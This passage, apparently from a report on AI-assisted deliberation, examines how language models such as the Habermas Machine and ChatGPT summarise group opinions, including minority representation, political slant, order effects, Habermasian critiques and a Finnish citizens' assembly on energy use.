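In a group that splits four to one, the difference could be large. If the model never receives one of the four similar opinions, the other three still supply most of its content, but nobody else supplies the dissenter's objection if that is left out. The loss might therefore be 0.3 points for each member of the majority and 1.15 for the dissenter, an average of 0.47. Losses of 0.55 for each majority member and 0.15 for the dissenter would have the same average, but the dissenter's opinion would then hardly affect the text even when the model had it.

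A real jury should not deceive its members like this, but its facilitator could compare drafts the model writes with and without one juror's opinion. Drafts differ by chance, so the facilitator would need several of each. If the two sets look alike, either somebody else made the same points or the juror's opinion had no effect.

### Measuring which way a statement leans

Tessler and colleagues analysed the wording of the Habermas Machine's statements with text embeddings, the lists of numbers that also helped researchers match ideas by meaning in the MIT student assembly. Each list had 768 numbers. The calculation has four steps:

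1. Embed a plain "yes" to the question, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and a plain "no". The line between them is the position axis.
2. Embed every opinion and group statement, and find where each falls along that line. This gives each text one score for how far it leans towards "yes".
3. Divide the participants into a majority and a minority, according to which side of neutral they chose before the discussion.
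4. Find the weights that best reproduce the statements' scores from the opinions' scores.

If oᵢ is the score of person i's opinion and g is the score of the group statement, the last step fits

g ≈ w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + wₙoₙ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The minority's weight is the sum of its members' weights. The team estimated it separately for each kind of split, such as four to one or three to two, and then averaged the results.

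Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision then moves towards the minority. The revised statements therefore give minorities slightly more than a proportional share, although someone who wants a text that nobody rejects would probably welcome that.

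A statement can have the right weight and still omit the minority's reason. Suppose five people discuss whether to close a high street to cars on Saturdays. Four support the closure, and their opinions each score 0.8. The fifth opposes it because she drives her father, who cannot walk far, to the pharmacy there. Her opinion scores 0.3. If the group statement scores 0.7, her weight w satisfies

0.3w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.7

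so w is 0.2, which is exactly one person's share in a group of five. Either of these invented statements might score 0.7:

- We support closing the street on Saturdays, although some of us have reservations.
- We support closing the street on Saturdays if drivers can still bring people who cannot walk far to the pharmacy.

Only the second would help her father. The measure treats them as equal because it keeps only one number for the text's stance and discards the rest of the embedding, including most of what might distinguish a pharmacy from a vague reservation. Softer wording could also move a score towards the middle without adding anything the minority said, so the rise from 0.29 to 0.36 may partly reflect more cautious support for the majority's view. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites a similar warning from earlier research that opinion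 summaries can be semantically similar and still suppress minority viewpoints.

The scores are also rough. Across individual opinions, they correlated at 0.64 with the positions people had reported, so they accounted for 41% of the variation. That is good enough for averages over hundreds of discussions but not for judging a single statement. 96% of the group statements scored within the range of the group members' opinions, so the model probably did not often take a more extreme position than anyone in the group. However, a statement that copied a majority member's opinion would also score within that range.

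Another limitation matters more to a dissenter, who gains nothing if only other groups' minorities are represented. The weight of 0.29 is an average, and it would be the same if half the groups gave their minorities a weight of 0.58 and the other half gave them none. Chooi and colleagues object that an average guarantees nothing in a particular group, which is part of their case for a voting rule with a proportional veto.

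Human ratings support the Habermas Machine less strongly than the weights do. Outside raters found no reliable difference between its first drafts and human mediators' statements in fairness or in whether they included the minority's view. Because this was only a comparison, both kinds of statement could have left that view out.

### Which way participants moved

In the three main cohorts, 803 of the 1,047 discussions began with some disagreement, and the majority grew somewhat more often than the minority. Even an even-handed compromise might have this effect, since people in the minority have further to move, but it should not change the group's average opinion.

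Suppose four people rate a proposal 6 out of 7 and one rates it 2, for an average of 5.2. If the statement's position is also 5.2 and everyone moves a quarter of the way towards it, the four drop to 5.8, the dissenter rises to 2.8, and the average stays at 5.2. In the experiments, however, average opinion moved towards the majority's side in all three cohorts.

The majority may have had better reasons, in which case the shift is not a sign of unfairness. The statements may also have presented the majority's reasons more persuasively, or participants may have seen which way the group leaned and gone along with it. Tessler and colleagues checked whether participants moved further towards the majority when more of the statements they read leaned that way. They found no significant relationship, and concluded that the contents of the statements, rather than mere exposure to majority views, had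 caused the shift. A null result is not enough to support that conclusion. The check also used the same one-number scores, so it cannot show whether the statements presented both sides' reasons equally well.

### Scoring summaries against individual opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (released in October 2025 and since revised) tests much larger groups and scores how well a summary represents each opinion. The study collected 3,000 opinions, from 300 US residents on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open-ended, such as how to improve tipping.

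Five language models wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. The researchers used 80% of these responses to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict a person's ratings from the question, the person's opinion and the summary.

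The people who rated the summaries had not contributed to them, so they were judging whether a summary of other people's opinions also covered their own. That makes sense for a public consultation, where most residents never take part, but jurors have a stronger claim to find their own points in the text.

The researchers then had 18 models summarise the opinions and used DeliberationJudge to score each summary against every opinion in its input. Averaged over all four criteria, the models scored between 0.55 and 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

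The team studied minorities using two sets of 1,000 opinions, one about US tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. The self-described minority were people who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. The team identified a second minority by using a statistical method to find opinions with unusual content. The table shows how much lower minority opinions scored for representativeness than the rest.

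| Opinions compared with the rest | Tariffs | AI and daily life | All ten original questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described minority | Up to 0.08, depending on the model | About 0.02 | Not tested |
| Statistically unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| Chosen at random, as a control | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 |

The random control rules out the difference in group size as the cause of the gaps. The gaps are also consistent across models. Averaged over the ten questions, every model scored 0.031 to 0.040 lower on the unusual opinions. But the gaps are fairly small. One step on the original five-point rating scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the largest gap is about two-thirds of a step and the ten-question averages are less than a third.

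### Feeling unusual and being unusual

Of the people in at least one of the two minorities, fewer than 10% were in both. On tariffs, the statistical method selected 108 people. If the reported intersection rate of 1.8% refers to all 1,000 opinions, about 110 people described themselves as a minority and 18 were in both groups. If the two labels were unrelated, about 12 people would be expected in both.

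The statistical method, called the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the area around a text's embedding is with the areas around its 20 nearest neighbours:

LOF(x) = average density around x's neighbours / density around x

A value of 2 means x's neighbours are in areas twice as crowded as x's own, so x is relatively isolated. The researchers selected the 10% of opinions with the highest values. One came from a person who used AI for help with fermenting kombucha. Another argued that tariffs would help restart public conversations about race. Neither writer had described their opinion as unusual.

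Some people who described themselves as being in the minority had expressed quite ordinary views. One was unsure about the effect of tariffs and wanted more data, as many others did. The researchers suggest that summaries leave out such people's views because they express them less confidently or clearly. If so, asking them to explain their views a little more might help more than changing the summarising model.

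Neither method singles out the people on the smaller side of a yes-or-no debate, who are its most obvious minority. On tariffs, the researchers looked for unusual opinions separately among people who were positive, negative and neutral, so someone on the larger side with an unusual reason could count as a minority, while someone on the smaller side with a reason common on that side would not. People who described themselves as a minority were comparing themselves with the whole country, and may have misjudged where most people stood. The study therefore does not test the Habermas Machine's weight of 0.29, which concerns the smaller side.

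### How far to trust the judge

General language models are poor substitutes for human raters, though researchers would prefer them because using them as judges requires no training data. For representativeness, their best correlation with people's ratings was only about 0.30 to 0.35. The task is difficult because the model has to predict how one particular person would react. People with similar opinions may disagree about whether a summary represents them fairly, and a short written opinion may not show which part matters most to its writer.

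DeliberationJudge did better, with a correlation of 0.50 for representativeness. Its lead shrinks when the general models see examples of human ratings. GPT-5 reached 0.42 after seeing five. DeliberationJudge still leaves about three-quarters of the variation in people's ratings unexplained, though some of that is probably noise, because only one person supplied each rating.

The judge also works poorly on new subjects. The researchers collected opinions and ratings on two new questions, about banning phones in schools and flexible working. The judge's rank correlation with people's ratings of representativeness fell from 0.47 on the original questions to 0.20 on the new ones. For informativeness it fell to 0.05, which is close to useless. A jury studying a new subject would need to collect its own ratings before it could rely on this judge.

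A more basic doubt is that the gaps may come from DeliberationJudge rather than from the summaries. It was trained mostly on common opinions, so it may give lower scores to unusual ones even when a summary covers them well. The random control cannot detect this, because opinions chosen at random are mostly ordinary. A better control would add a sentence to the summary stating the unusual opinion outright, then check whether the gap closes. It would be better still to ask the people who wrote the opinions whether the summary represents them.

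### Unfair or merely proportional

The earlier objection, that a proportional summary also produces a gap, would apply even with a perfect judge. Suppose 80 of 100 people support a policy and 20 oppose it, and a ten-sentence summary gives supporters eight sentences and opponents two. If people rate the summary by how much of it expresses their view, supporters give it 0.8 and opponents give it 0.2. If they rate it by whether their view appears at all, everyone gives it 1. The gap between the two groups is therefore either 0.6 or zero, depending on how people interpret the question. Raters in the study were asked how far the summary reflected their perspective, which can be read either way.

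The gaps therefore suggest that rare opinions get less coverage, but not that they get less than their share. To test that, the researchers would need to measure the gap for a summary deliberately written to be proportional. They could also record separately whether each view appears and how much space it gets.

Other researchers make including minority views part of the test. In *WARP* (2026), which concerns systems that report a population's opinions, one prompt tells a judging model that covering only the majority's view is less fair than including rare perspectives, however large the majority is. The prompt allows that rare opinions may get disproportionate space. By that standard, a proportional summary that drops a view held by 2% of people is unfair.

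The size of the group should affect which standard applies. A 400-word summary of 1,000 opinions has less than half a word per person, and few people would object if it left out one person's minor point. For a jury of 20, the same length allows 20 words per juror, so the drafter would need a much stronger justification for omitting anyone's main reason.

The number of people who hold a view is also a poor guide to how much it matters. In the high-street example, one person in five knew about the problem with the pharmacy, and the council would need to hear about it even if she were one in a thousand. Similarly, under US law, anyone may comment on a proposed federal regulation, and the agency has to answer significant comments even if few people made them.

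Language models may be especially bad at preserving this kind of knowledge. *DOCKET* (2026) compares comments on proposed US rules written by language models with comments written by people. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims and 16% of the human ones, while personal experience made up only 0.8% of the models' claims. *DOCKET* did not test summaries of human comments, but it argues that a summarising tool with the same habit would give an agency only "what the median lawyer would have said". This is plausible, but a model should be much less likely to leave out people's experiences when they are in its input than when it has to invent them.

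A jury is small enough that its text can be checked against what each member said. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) offers a useful method for debates in the European Parliament. The method extracts what a summary attributes to each speaker and compares it with what the speaker said. Unlike a single score for representativeness, this distinguishes leaving a speaker out from attributing to them something they didn't say. It works only if the summary attributes points to people, so a jury that wants to keep its members anonymous would have to use a private version with names or numbers.

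### Political slant

A model might also under-represent a view because of its politics rather than its rarity. Most recent tests of this use news articles. For *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) collected articles about the same events from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets and had 13 models summarise them. They separately measured equal fairness, which requires each political leaning to get the same share of the summary's sentences, and ratio fairness, which requires the summary to match the mix in the original articles.

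A summary can satisfy both standards only if the opinions are evenly divided. For the Bloomfield Track jurors, a summary with seven, three and two sentences for the three positions would have perfect ratio fairness, but its largest and smallest shares would differ by 42 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues found that the models consistently underrepresented centrist views and overrepresented partisan ones. Mid-sized models generally did better than the largest. Instructions to be fair helped some models but not others, so a jury cannot assume that adding "represent everyone fairly" to the prompt will help.

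Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found nearly the opposite. They instructed nine models to write faithful, centrist, left-wing or right-wing summaries of news, and the results tended towards the centre. The two studies used different models, prompts and methods of classifying text, so they may not contradict each other. For instance, a sentence that reports a quarrel between two parties might look centrist to one classifier and partisan to another. Neither study is enough on its own to show which way language models lean.

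Moving text towards the centre can give news readers a more neutral account, which they may welcome, but it can be harmful for a jury. According to *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), browsers with built-in AI gave less slanted summaries for 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. Microsoft's Edge did so for 53% of right-leaning articles, a far higher share than for left-leaning ones. A juror with a strong view wants the summary to report it at full strength. A system that toned down one side's opinions more often than the other's would misrepresent the disagreement, even if every sentence sounded balanced.

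These studies are only indirect evidence about juries. Professional journalists wrote the articles, which are much longer than a juror's paragraph, and many jury questions do not divide people into left and right.

### Whether the order of opinions matters

A model might give more weight to the opinions that come first in its input. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for AI-assisted deliberation, cite the ten-question study as showing that summaries are sensitive to input order. A differently worded abstract of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* on a Stanford University website makes the same claim. The revised study still mentions order bias in its list of contributions, but its analysis found none.

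For that analysis, the researchers took summaries by GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B of the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions on tariffs and on AI. They averaged the representativeness scores for each group of 20 consecutive positions in the list. The averages rose and fell with no consistent trend. This is better evidence than a sentence in an abstract, but the analysis compares different opinions at different positions, and DeliberationJudge's errors could hide a small effect.

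Moving the same text to different positions is a more sensitive test. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) used 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly. Each kind of article was closer in meaning to the summary when it came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a similarity measure. Similarity did not differ between the second and third positions.

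Two other measures, shared wording and factual consistency, showed no significant effect. Huang and colleagues also reordered their articles and found no significant differences in quality or fairness. The effect Ma found is therefore probably small or specific to certain models and tasks, and it is unclear whether a reader would notice it.

A jury's organiser can test whether the order of the opinions affects which ones the model includes, without waiting for researchers to settle the question. With 20 short opinions, the organiser can ask the model for ten drafts, shuffling the list before each one, and check whether any juror's point appears only when that juror's opinion is near the top.

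## Whether an endorsed statement amounts to a consensus

Political theorists disagree about whether a statement counts as a consensus if a group endorses it without having worked it out together. They often argue the point by asking what Jürgen Habermas would have thought of the Habermas Machine. Several readers of Habermas think that Tessler and colleagues misunderstood him when they chose the name. Reber, in *AI and Deliberation. Moving from Sophisticated Polling to the Order of Discourse*, calls the machine "misnamed" and closer to a sophisticated survey than to deliberation. He counts the name among the last misinterpretations that Habermas, who died in March 2026 (Pensky, *Jürgen Habermas*, 2026), lived to see.

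### What Habermas meant by agreement

Habermas distinguished two ways of getting other people to agree. A speaker who acts strategically wants a particular result and uses whatever will produce it, such as a threat or a favour. Speakers who act communicatively give reasons, listen to objections and are ready to change their own minds. Agreement reached communicatively has an authority that a threat cannot give it, because people were moved only by what Habermas called the "forceless force of the better argument".

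That authority depends on fair conditions. The discussion must not exclude anyone with something relevant to contribute, nobody may coerce anyone else, and participants must be free to question everything, including the procedure. But Habermas did not think a good discussion has to end in agreement. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) points out that he even called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. Participants have to be open to agreeing, since otherwise they would only be trying to impose their positions, but they may finish without agreeing. The resulting decision is only presumed to be rational, and anybody may reopen it later.

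In the invented town-centre jury, 17 of 20 jurors supported closing the high street on Saturdays for a one-year trial. The other three would have some reason to accept the result if they had explained their objections and heard the answers, although they could still argue against it. If the chair had cut them off, the vote would show only how many jurors were on each side.

Some objections to the Habermas Machine are objections to private mediation. We can identify them by imagining a human facilitator who follows the same steps, interviewing each juror alone, drafting a statement, asking each juror privately for criticisms and revising the text. If an objection applies equally to her, it is not about AI, though it may still be right.

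### Participants who never answer one another

According to Palomo Hernández, participants in the Habermas Machine's procedure only write twice and judge the machine's statements twice, always alone. They cannot defend a view or challenge anyone else's, so he concludes that the procedure is not deliberation. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, agree that adding statements together is no substitute for deliberation. They explain that in Habermas's theory, people's attitudes change because they have to justify themselves to each other.

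Palomo Hernández attributes participants' changes of mind to the machine's prediction of what they would accept, rather than to argument. That goes further than the evidence, because the statements contained reasons that participants may have found persuasive.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) is more cautious in its criticism. It calls the Habermas Machine result "underdetermined" rather than wrong, because the study relied on participants' rankings of statements and not on deliberation among the participants. People might rank a statement highly because it expresses a position they share or because its wording appeals to people whose positions differ, and the rankings would look the same in both cases.

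The critique round answers part of the objection. A participant who criticises a draft gives a reason, and the others can then read that reason in the revised statement. In an earlier example, a woman opposed the Saturday closure because she drives her father to a pharmacy on the high street. Her critique could lead to an exemption, which the other four could then vote for or against. But none of them could tell her that the pharmacy delivers, or ask how often she goes. Her reason would influence the text without anyone having tested it, and for Habermas an agreement gets its authority from that testing.

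Defenders can also point to the flaws of ordinary discussion, which Tessler and colleagues call slow and "unequally attentive to different voices". A jury dominated by a few confident speakers does not meet Habermas's conditions either. Writing in private removes much of the social pressure, so the Habermas Machine comes closer to meeting his condition that people be free from pressure, but it gives up his condition that they answer for their reasons. Revel and Pénigaud describe the same trade-off in voting, where a secret ballot protects people from coercion and an open one makes them accountable for their choice.

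The imaginary facilitator would do no better than the Habermas Machine if she only collected opinions. Palomo Hernández accepts that many of his criticisms apply to other "orchestrated" forms of deliberation, though he thinks the machine reproduces or worsens their limitations. But the facilitator could also carry arguments from one juror to another. She could tell the woman about the delivery service, for example, and ask whether it changes her view. A language model could do this too. Revel and Pénigaud propose a tool that would present each user with other perspectives and contrary facts before summarising everyone's considered opinions. The Habermas Machine lacks such a step, but developers could add one.

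According to *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, language models are not communicative agents in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what users write without reflecting on their own norms and changing course. A new procedure would not remove this difference between a model and a human facilitator, who can become convinced that her draft was unfair rather than just producing another.

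If a mediator only interprets what jurors say, the jurors don't need the mediator to believe it, since only their own agreement counts. But if the mediator also decides what goes into a draft, jurors may reasonably want somebody in that role who can answer for the decision.

### Agreement as a target

Habermas considers openness to agreement a condition of taking part in a discussion, whereas the Habermas Machine is designed to produce agreement. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine has failed if it produces no agreement, so a group cannot finish by discovering that its members' positions are irreconcilable. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can benefit deliberation but has doubts about what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" would bring about and whether it would be morally inclusive.

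The machine's method of choosing among drafts strengthens this objection. It selects the statement that participants will rank highest, whatever their reasons. Vague wording that offends nobody therefore does as well as a convincing argument if participants would rank the two equally. A person who chose words on that basis would be acting strategically in Habermas's sense.

Palomo Hernández traces the problem to the designers' idea of fairness, which he calls utilitarian because the 2022 system picked the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. The Habermas Machine replaced that average with a vote on rankings, so the label no longer fits well, but his broader point still applies. Both systems are designed to satisfy the preferences people already have, while deliberation should also give people room to consider what they ought to want. The critique round gives them a little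 room to do this, and Revel and Pénigaud call the machine a first step towards a more reflective process.

Tessler and colleagues answer in their later essay that the aim is common ground, which people can accept without fully believing. A statement of common ground can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which gives the group an agenda for its next discussion. They also describe the machine's texts as proposals that participants may criticise, approve or reject.

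This fits what such a system could do more closely than what happened in the experiments. The statements in the study mostly expressed shared views, and the procedure always produced a winner. Participants could give a low rating, but their final choice was between two texts written by the machine, and the group had no option to reject both. No group adopted a text under a rule of its own, so even the most popular texts were group statements rather than consensus statements.

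The endorsement question is also a poor measure of common ground. Participants said whether they personally agreed with a statement, but common ground does not require personal agreement. Someone might personally oppose a rise in the minimum wage but accept it as the starting point for discussing how large the rise should be. Someone else might agree with a whole statement but refuse to use it as a starting point because it avoids the main issue.

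Tessler and colleagues also mention that people who dislike an outcome may accept it as legitimate because the process was fair. Losing voters often do this after an election. But organisers could not cite this acceptance as proof of fairness, because participants might have misjudged a system whose workings they could not see.

Whether this objection applies to a human facilitator depends on her incentives. The human mediators in the experiments could earn a bonus for winning statements, so they had much the same goal as the machine and are open to the same criticism. The objection doesn't apply to a facilitator who only has to record where the jurors agree and differ, or to a language model with those instructions. But it would apply if a program then picked the model's draft with the highest predicted approval.

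### Conflict and the choice of question

Some theorists, including Chantal Mouffe, regard conflict as a permanent part of politics. On this view, a tool for finding agreement may hide disputes that people ought to have openly. Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine experiments narrowed politics before anyone wrote an opinion. The designers wanted "potentially divisive" questions that would not provoke offensive comments. One of their examples asked whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, which may suggest that these taxes have already risen a good deal. A search for divisive questions is also unlikely to produce one about something nearly everyone accepts, although political change sometimes begins when people challenge such things.

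He concedes that choosing questions is not strictly part of the machine, and that groups could use it on their own topics. Human organisers also control a jury's agenda, but some let jurors decline the question or answer a different one. Participants in the experiments could do neither.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a broader criticism, that technological fixes take the politics out of public decisions and bypass the organisations that link citizens to government. Palomo Hernández considers such organisations indispensable for connecting a small group's discussion with the wider public. The Habermas Machine deals only with individuals, not with organisations such as trade unions or tenants' associations. A jury chosen by lot also leaves these organisations out, except as witnesses, so anyone who accepts this criticism should have doubts about citizens' juries in general,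 whether a person or a language model drafts the statement.

A drafter can also word a statement so that it hides a conflict. Suppose a jury of landlords and tenants considers a cap on rents. A cap would leave tenants with money that would otherwise go to landlords, and no wording can change that. Both sides would probably endorse "We all want rents to be fair", but a council would learn more from "The tenants among us want a cap, and the landlords oppose it because they would lose income". Tessler and colleagues, citing Mouffe, say that AI mediation could bring out legitimate differences of this kind. A model or a facilitator can write the more informative statement just as easily, but neither is likely to if the reward is for endorsement.

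### What people gain by meeting

In *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines people in separate pods who develop policy by interacting only with the Habermas Machine. He does not think this is deliberation. He thinks the friction the machine avoids is useful because disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand each other's values. He also objects that the study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect their opponents. Without that evidence, it is hard to know whether the machine created only an "illusion of consensus".

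Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, but reply that how much this matters depends on the purpose. Former enemies may need to trust each other before any agreement can last, whereas a committee may only need to settle the wording of a document. They leave open whether people can write a good proposal and carry it out without that trust or empathy. They also argue that critics should consider the people who are affected by a decision but have no part in making it, since a digital process could include many more of them.

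Their surveys provide some evidence against the picture of people in pods. Participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They also often said they had learned about other viewpoints. But learning about a viewpoint is different from respecting the person who holds it, so these answers do not show whether participants respected one another.

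Tessler and colleagues also cite a study of an online platform for deliberative polls, where participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. Those participants talked to each other by video, so the result supports using software to chair a conversation but not to replace one.

Most of this criticism also applies to a human facilitator who interviews jurors separately, because the jurors still lose the benefits of meeting. The exception is the worry, raised in the Communications of the ACM essay and by Cohen and Kugelberg, that people may trust an AI's statements as neutral. Jurors might then endorse a statement more readily from an AI than from the facilitator, even though the wording is the same and no closer to a consensus.

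According to the essay, technology cannot optimise deliberation, though it might be able to optimise the search for consensus. The two are harder to separate in Habermas's theory, because an agreement gets its authority from the discussion that produced it.

### A text that informs or a text that decides

Revel and Pénigaud doubt that there is any single collective will for a text to express, partly because sensible voting rules can disagree, as they did over the five jurors' drafts. This can happen even when the rules use only rankings. Suppose four of seven voters rank three candidates A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and one ranks them C, B, A. If each person votes for their favourite, A wins with four votes. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, B beats A by nine points to eight. The rankings alone don't show which result the group "really" wants.

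They conclude that a synthesis can be a reasonable representation of what people think, but only one of several. It should respond to real changes in opinion, and readers should treat it as an interpretation that may be wrong. They compare it to a compass, which helps people find a direction without prescribing a route. A text that claimed to embody the people's will perfectly would be dangerous, because those in power could use it to silence opponents by claiming that the opponents share that will.

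Revel and Pénigaud use Habermas's description of democratic politics as running on two tracks. On the informal track, people in cafés, unions and newspapers discover problems and develop reasons, without having to decide anything. On the formal track, parliaments, courts and agencies make binding decisions and justify them to citizens. Revel and Pénigaud would use AI-written syntheses on the informal track, to help people see what they share and where they differ. They warn against using the syntheses to bind anyone or to justify a decision officials have already made.

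A citizens' jury falls between the two tracks because a public body commissions it, but it usually only advises. A sponsor treats the jury's text as a contribution to public judgement when it replies to each recommendation with reasons, but uses the text to end the argument when it merely announces that "the citizens have reached a consensus", even if 95% of jurors endorsed it. This criticism applies to the sponsor's use of the text, whether a model, a facilitator or the jurors wrote it.

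Jurors who only advise can still deliberate, because they can weigh what the sponsor should do, and they have good reason to take care if they expect a serious reply. Revel and Pénigaud anticipate that some theorists might object to their proposal on the grounds that deliberation means weighing a course of action, so people whose conclusion binds nobody are not deliberating. If sound, this objection would also rule out most citizens' juries.

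### An argument that nobody holds

A group's views may not fit together into one argument, even if everyone speaks freely and nobody manipulates the wording. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma. Suppose three jurors agree that the council should close the high street on Saturdays if and only if the air would become cleaner, the shops would keep their trade, and the buses could take another route.

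| | Cleaner air? | Shops keep their trade? | Another bus route? | Close the street? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Juror B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Juror C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, and together they imply that the council should close the street, but all three jurors think it should not. In the standard version of the dilemma, which has only two premises, the conclusion loses by two votes to one.

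A drafter who collected the points with majority support would write a valid argument for closing the street, but no juror reasons that way. If the drafter started from the conclusion instead, all three jurors would endorse "We oppose the closure", but two of them would reject any single reason the drafter added. A text that gave all three reasons would not represent any juror's view either, because each juror accepts only one of them.

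List and Pettit proved in 2002 that better vote-counting cannot remove the dilemma. Their theorem covers any rule that accepts every consistent set of individual judgements, gives each person equal weight and treats all propositions alike. When propositions are connected as they are here, such a rule will sometimes produce collective judgements that are incomplete or contradict each other. A group can avoid this by voting only on the premises or only on the conclusion, but it must then decide which matters more, and in the example that decision determines whether the street closes.

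The Habermas Machine's vote avoids the contradiction because participants rank whole statements instead of voting on each sentence. The contradiction could still arise in drafting if the model combines the most popular points. Critiques would probably expose a recommendation that all three jurors reject, but neither they nor the imaginary facilitator could supply a shared reason if none exists. A drafter can only arrange the judgements people already have. If the jurors met, however, B and C might change A's judgement by showing A a workable bus route, and A would then favour closing the street.

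An accurate statement for these jurors would be "We all oppose the closure, each for a different reason". If they adopted it unanimously, it would be a consensus statement under the jury's own rule. Habermas set a stricter standard, holding that a consensus rests on reasons that convince everyone in the same way, whereas people can accept a compromise for reasons of their own. The jurors have no consensus by that standard, but their statement would still help the council if it listed the reasons. It would show that finding another bus route would win over only juror A, and that the council would have to answer a second objection to get a majority.

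## Using a language model in a real citizens' jury

The experiments with the Habermas Machine ended once participants had ranked its statements. A real jury hands its text to a public body that has to respond to it, and the jurors must be willing to present the text as their own. Organisers can give a language model many jobs besides writing the statement, some of which carry less risk.

### Statement writing among the other tasks

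The table lists eleven tasks that a model could do in a jury or assembly and shows which of them a Finnish assembly gave to ChatGPT in early 2025.

| Stage | Possible task for a model | Used in the Finnish assembly? |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Translate | No |
| Planning | Sort the public's suggestions for the agenda | No |
| Learning | Simplify and summarise background material | Yes, for a government climate plan |
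| Learning | Help participants form questions for experts | Yes |
| Learning | Answer participants' factual questions | No |
| Deliberation | Facilitate discussions | No |
| Deliberation | Measure the quality of discussions | No |
| Deliberation | Argue against an emerging agreement | No |
| Deliberation | Combine the results of several groups | Yes, for facts and recommendations |
| Deliberation | Write a consensus statement | No |
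| Follow-up | Explain the results to the public | No |

Translation is the most common AI feature on digital participation platforms, appearing on 19 of the 30 covered by People Powered's *Using AI during a participatory process, part 1*. A bad group statement misreports everyone at once, rather than distorting what one person said, as a bad translation can. Combining results is also close to writing the statement, because whoever decides that two proposals are the same has already done some of the drafting.

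### The Finnish assembly on energy

Researchers from the University of Turku and the Finnish Environment Institute ran the Citizens' Assembly on Energy Consumption in January and February 2025. They invited 8,000 randomly chosen adults and selected 54 of the 186 who volunteered. The participants met online on two evenings and in Helsinki on two weekends. Their task was to list the main facts about Finland's energy system and recommend how the government should influence household energy use. *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* ("AI in support of deliberative citizen discussion"; Jäske, Leino and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers used ChatGPT 4o and what participants and moderators thought of it.

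The organisers first asked ChatGPT to summarise the climate plan in 700 to 1,000 words. Its early summaries were about 300 words long and covered topics almost at random. After the organisers made the prompt more precise, ChatGPT produced several versions of about 500 words. The organisers chose one and added missing details themselves.

Participants had more contact with the model when they questioned experts. At the first meeting, small groups wrote as many questions as they liked, and ChatGPT reduced them to nine. At the second, the groups wrote questions without it. At the third, the model again produced nine questions, this time from everyone's suggestions on energy poverty. For the last topic, energy advice, each group's moderator used it to condense the group's questions to two, which the group could put in order but not edit. Afterwards, participants and moderators rated the questions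 from 0 to 10.

| Meeting | Who produced the final questions | Useful, according to participants | Clear, according to participants | Varied, according to participants | Varied, according to moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ChatGPT | 7.9 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Second | Participants | 5.6 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Third | ChatGPT | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 2.6 |

Participants found ChatGPT's first set of questions more useful than their own, so these ratings don't show that people write better questions than the model. The topics also changed between meetings. Jäske and colleagues suggest that general, descriptive questions suited an introduction to the energy system but not narrower subjects such as energy poverty. Participants may also have been more easily disappointed at the third meeting because they had written their own questions the day before.

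The stronger evidence is the organisers' observation that ChatGPT's first set left out many "why" questions and questions that challenged the experts' main message, such as whether Finland has to belong to the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left. When participants wrote their own questions, the experts told the organisers afterwards that they had been put on the spot. At the third meeting, by contrast, ChatGPT gave nearly every group the same questions about energy advice, and participants complained that these were too general. A few comments described the model's questions as very descriptive and "nice".

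The organisers then used ChatGPT in two ways on material for the statement itself. Participants had written 27 preliminary facts, which the model grouped and condensed into at most ten. Small groups checked and edited these, and the assembly voted to keep eight. A later fact-check found only one that needed correcting. But the editing took longer than the organisers had allowed, and moderators rated the edited facts only 3.6 out of 10 for how finished they were.

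For the more than 120 preliminary recommendations, the model's only task was to group similar ones under headings. Participants merged and rewrote them, voted on each recommendation by paper ballot and adopted 22. They approved the whole statement unanimously by a show of hands, which made it a consensus statement under their own rule. Moderators said the grouping made it easier to combine proposals and remove duplicates, though one warned that it could lose interesting details.

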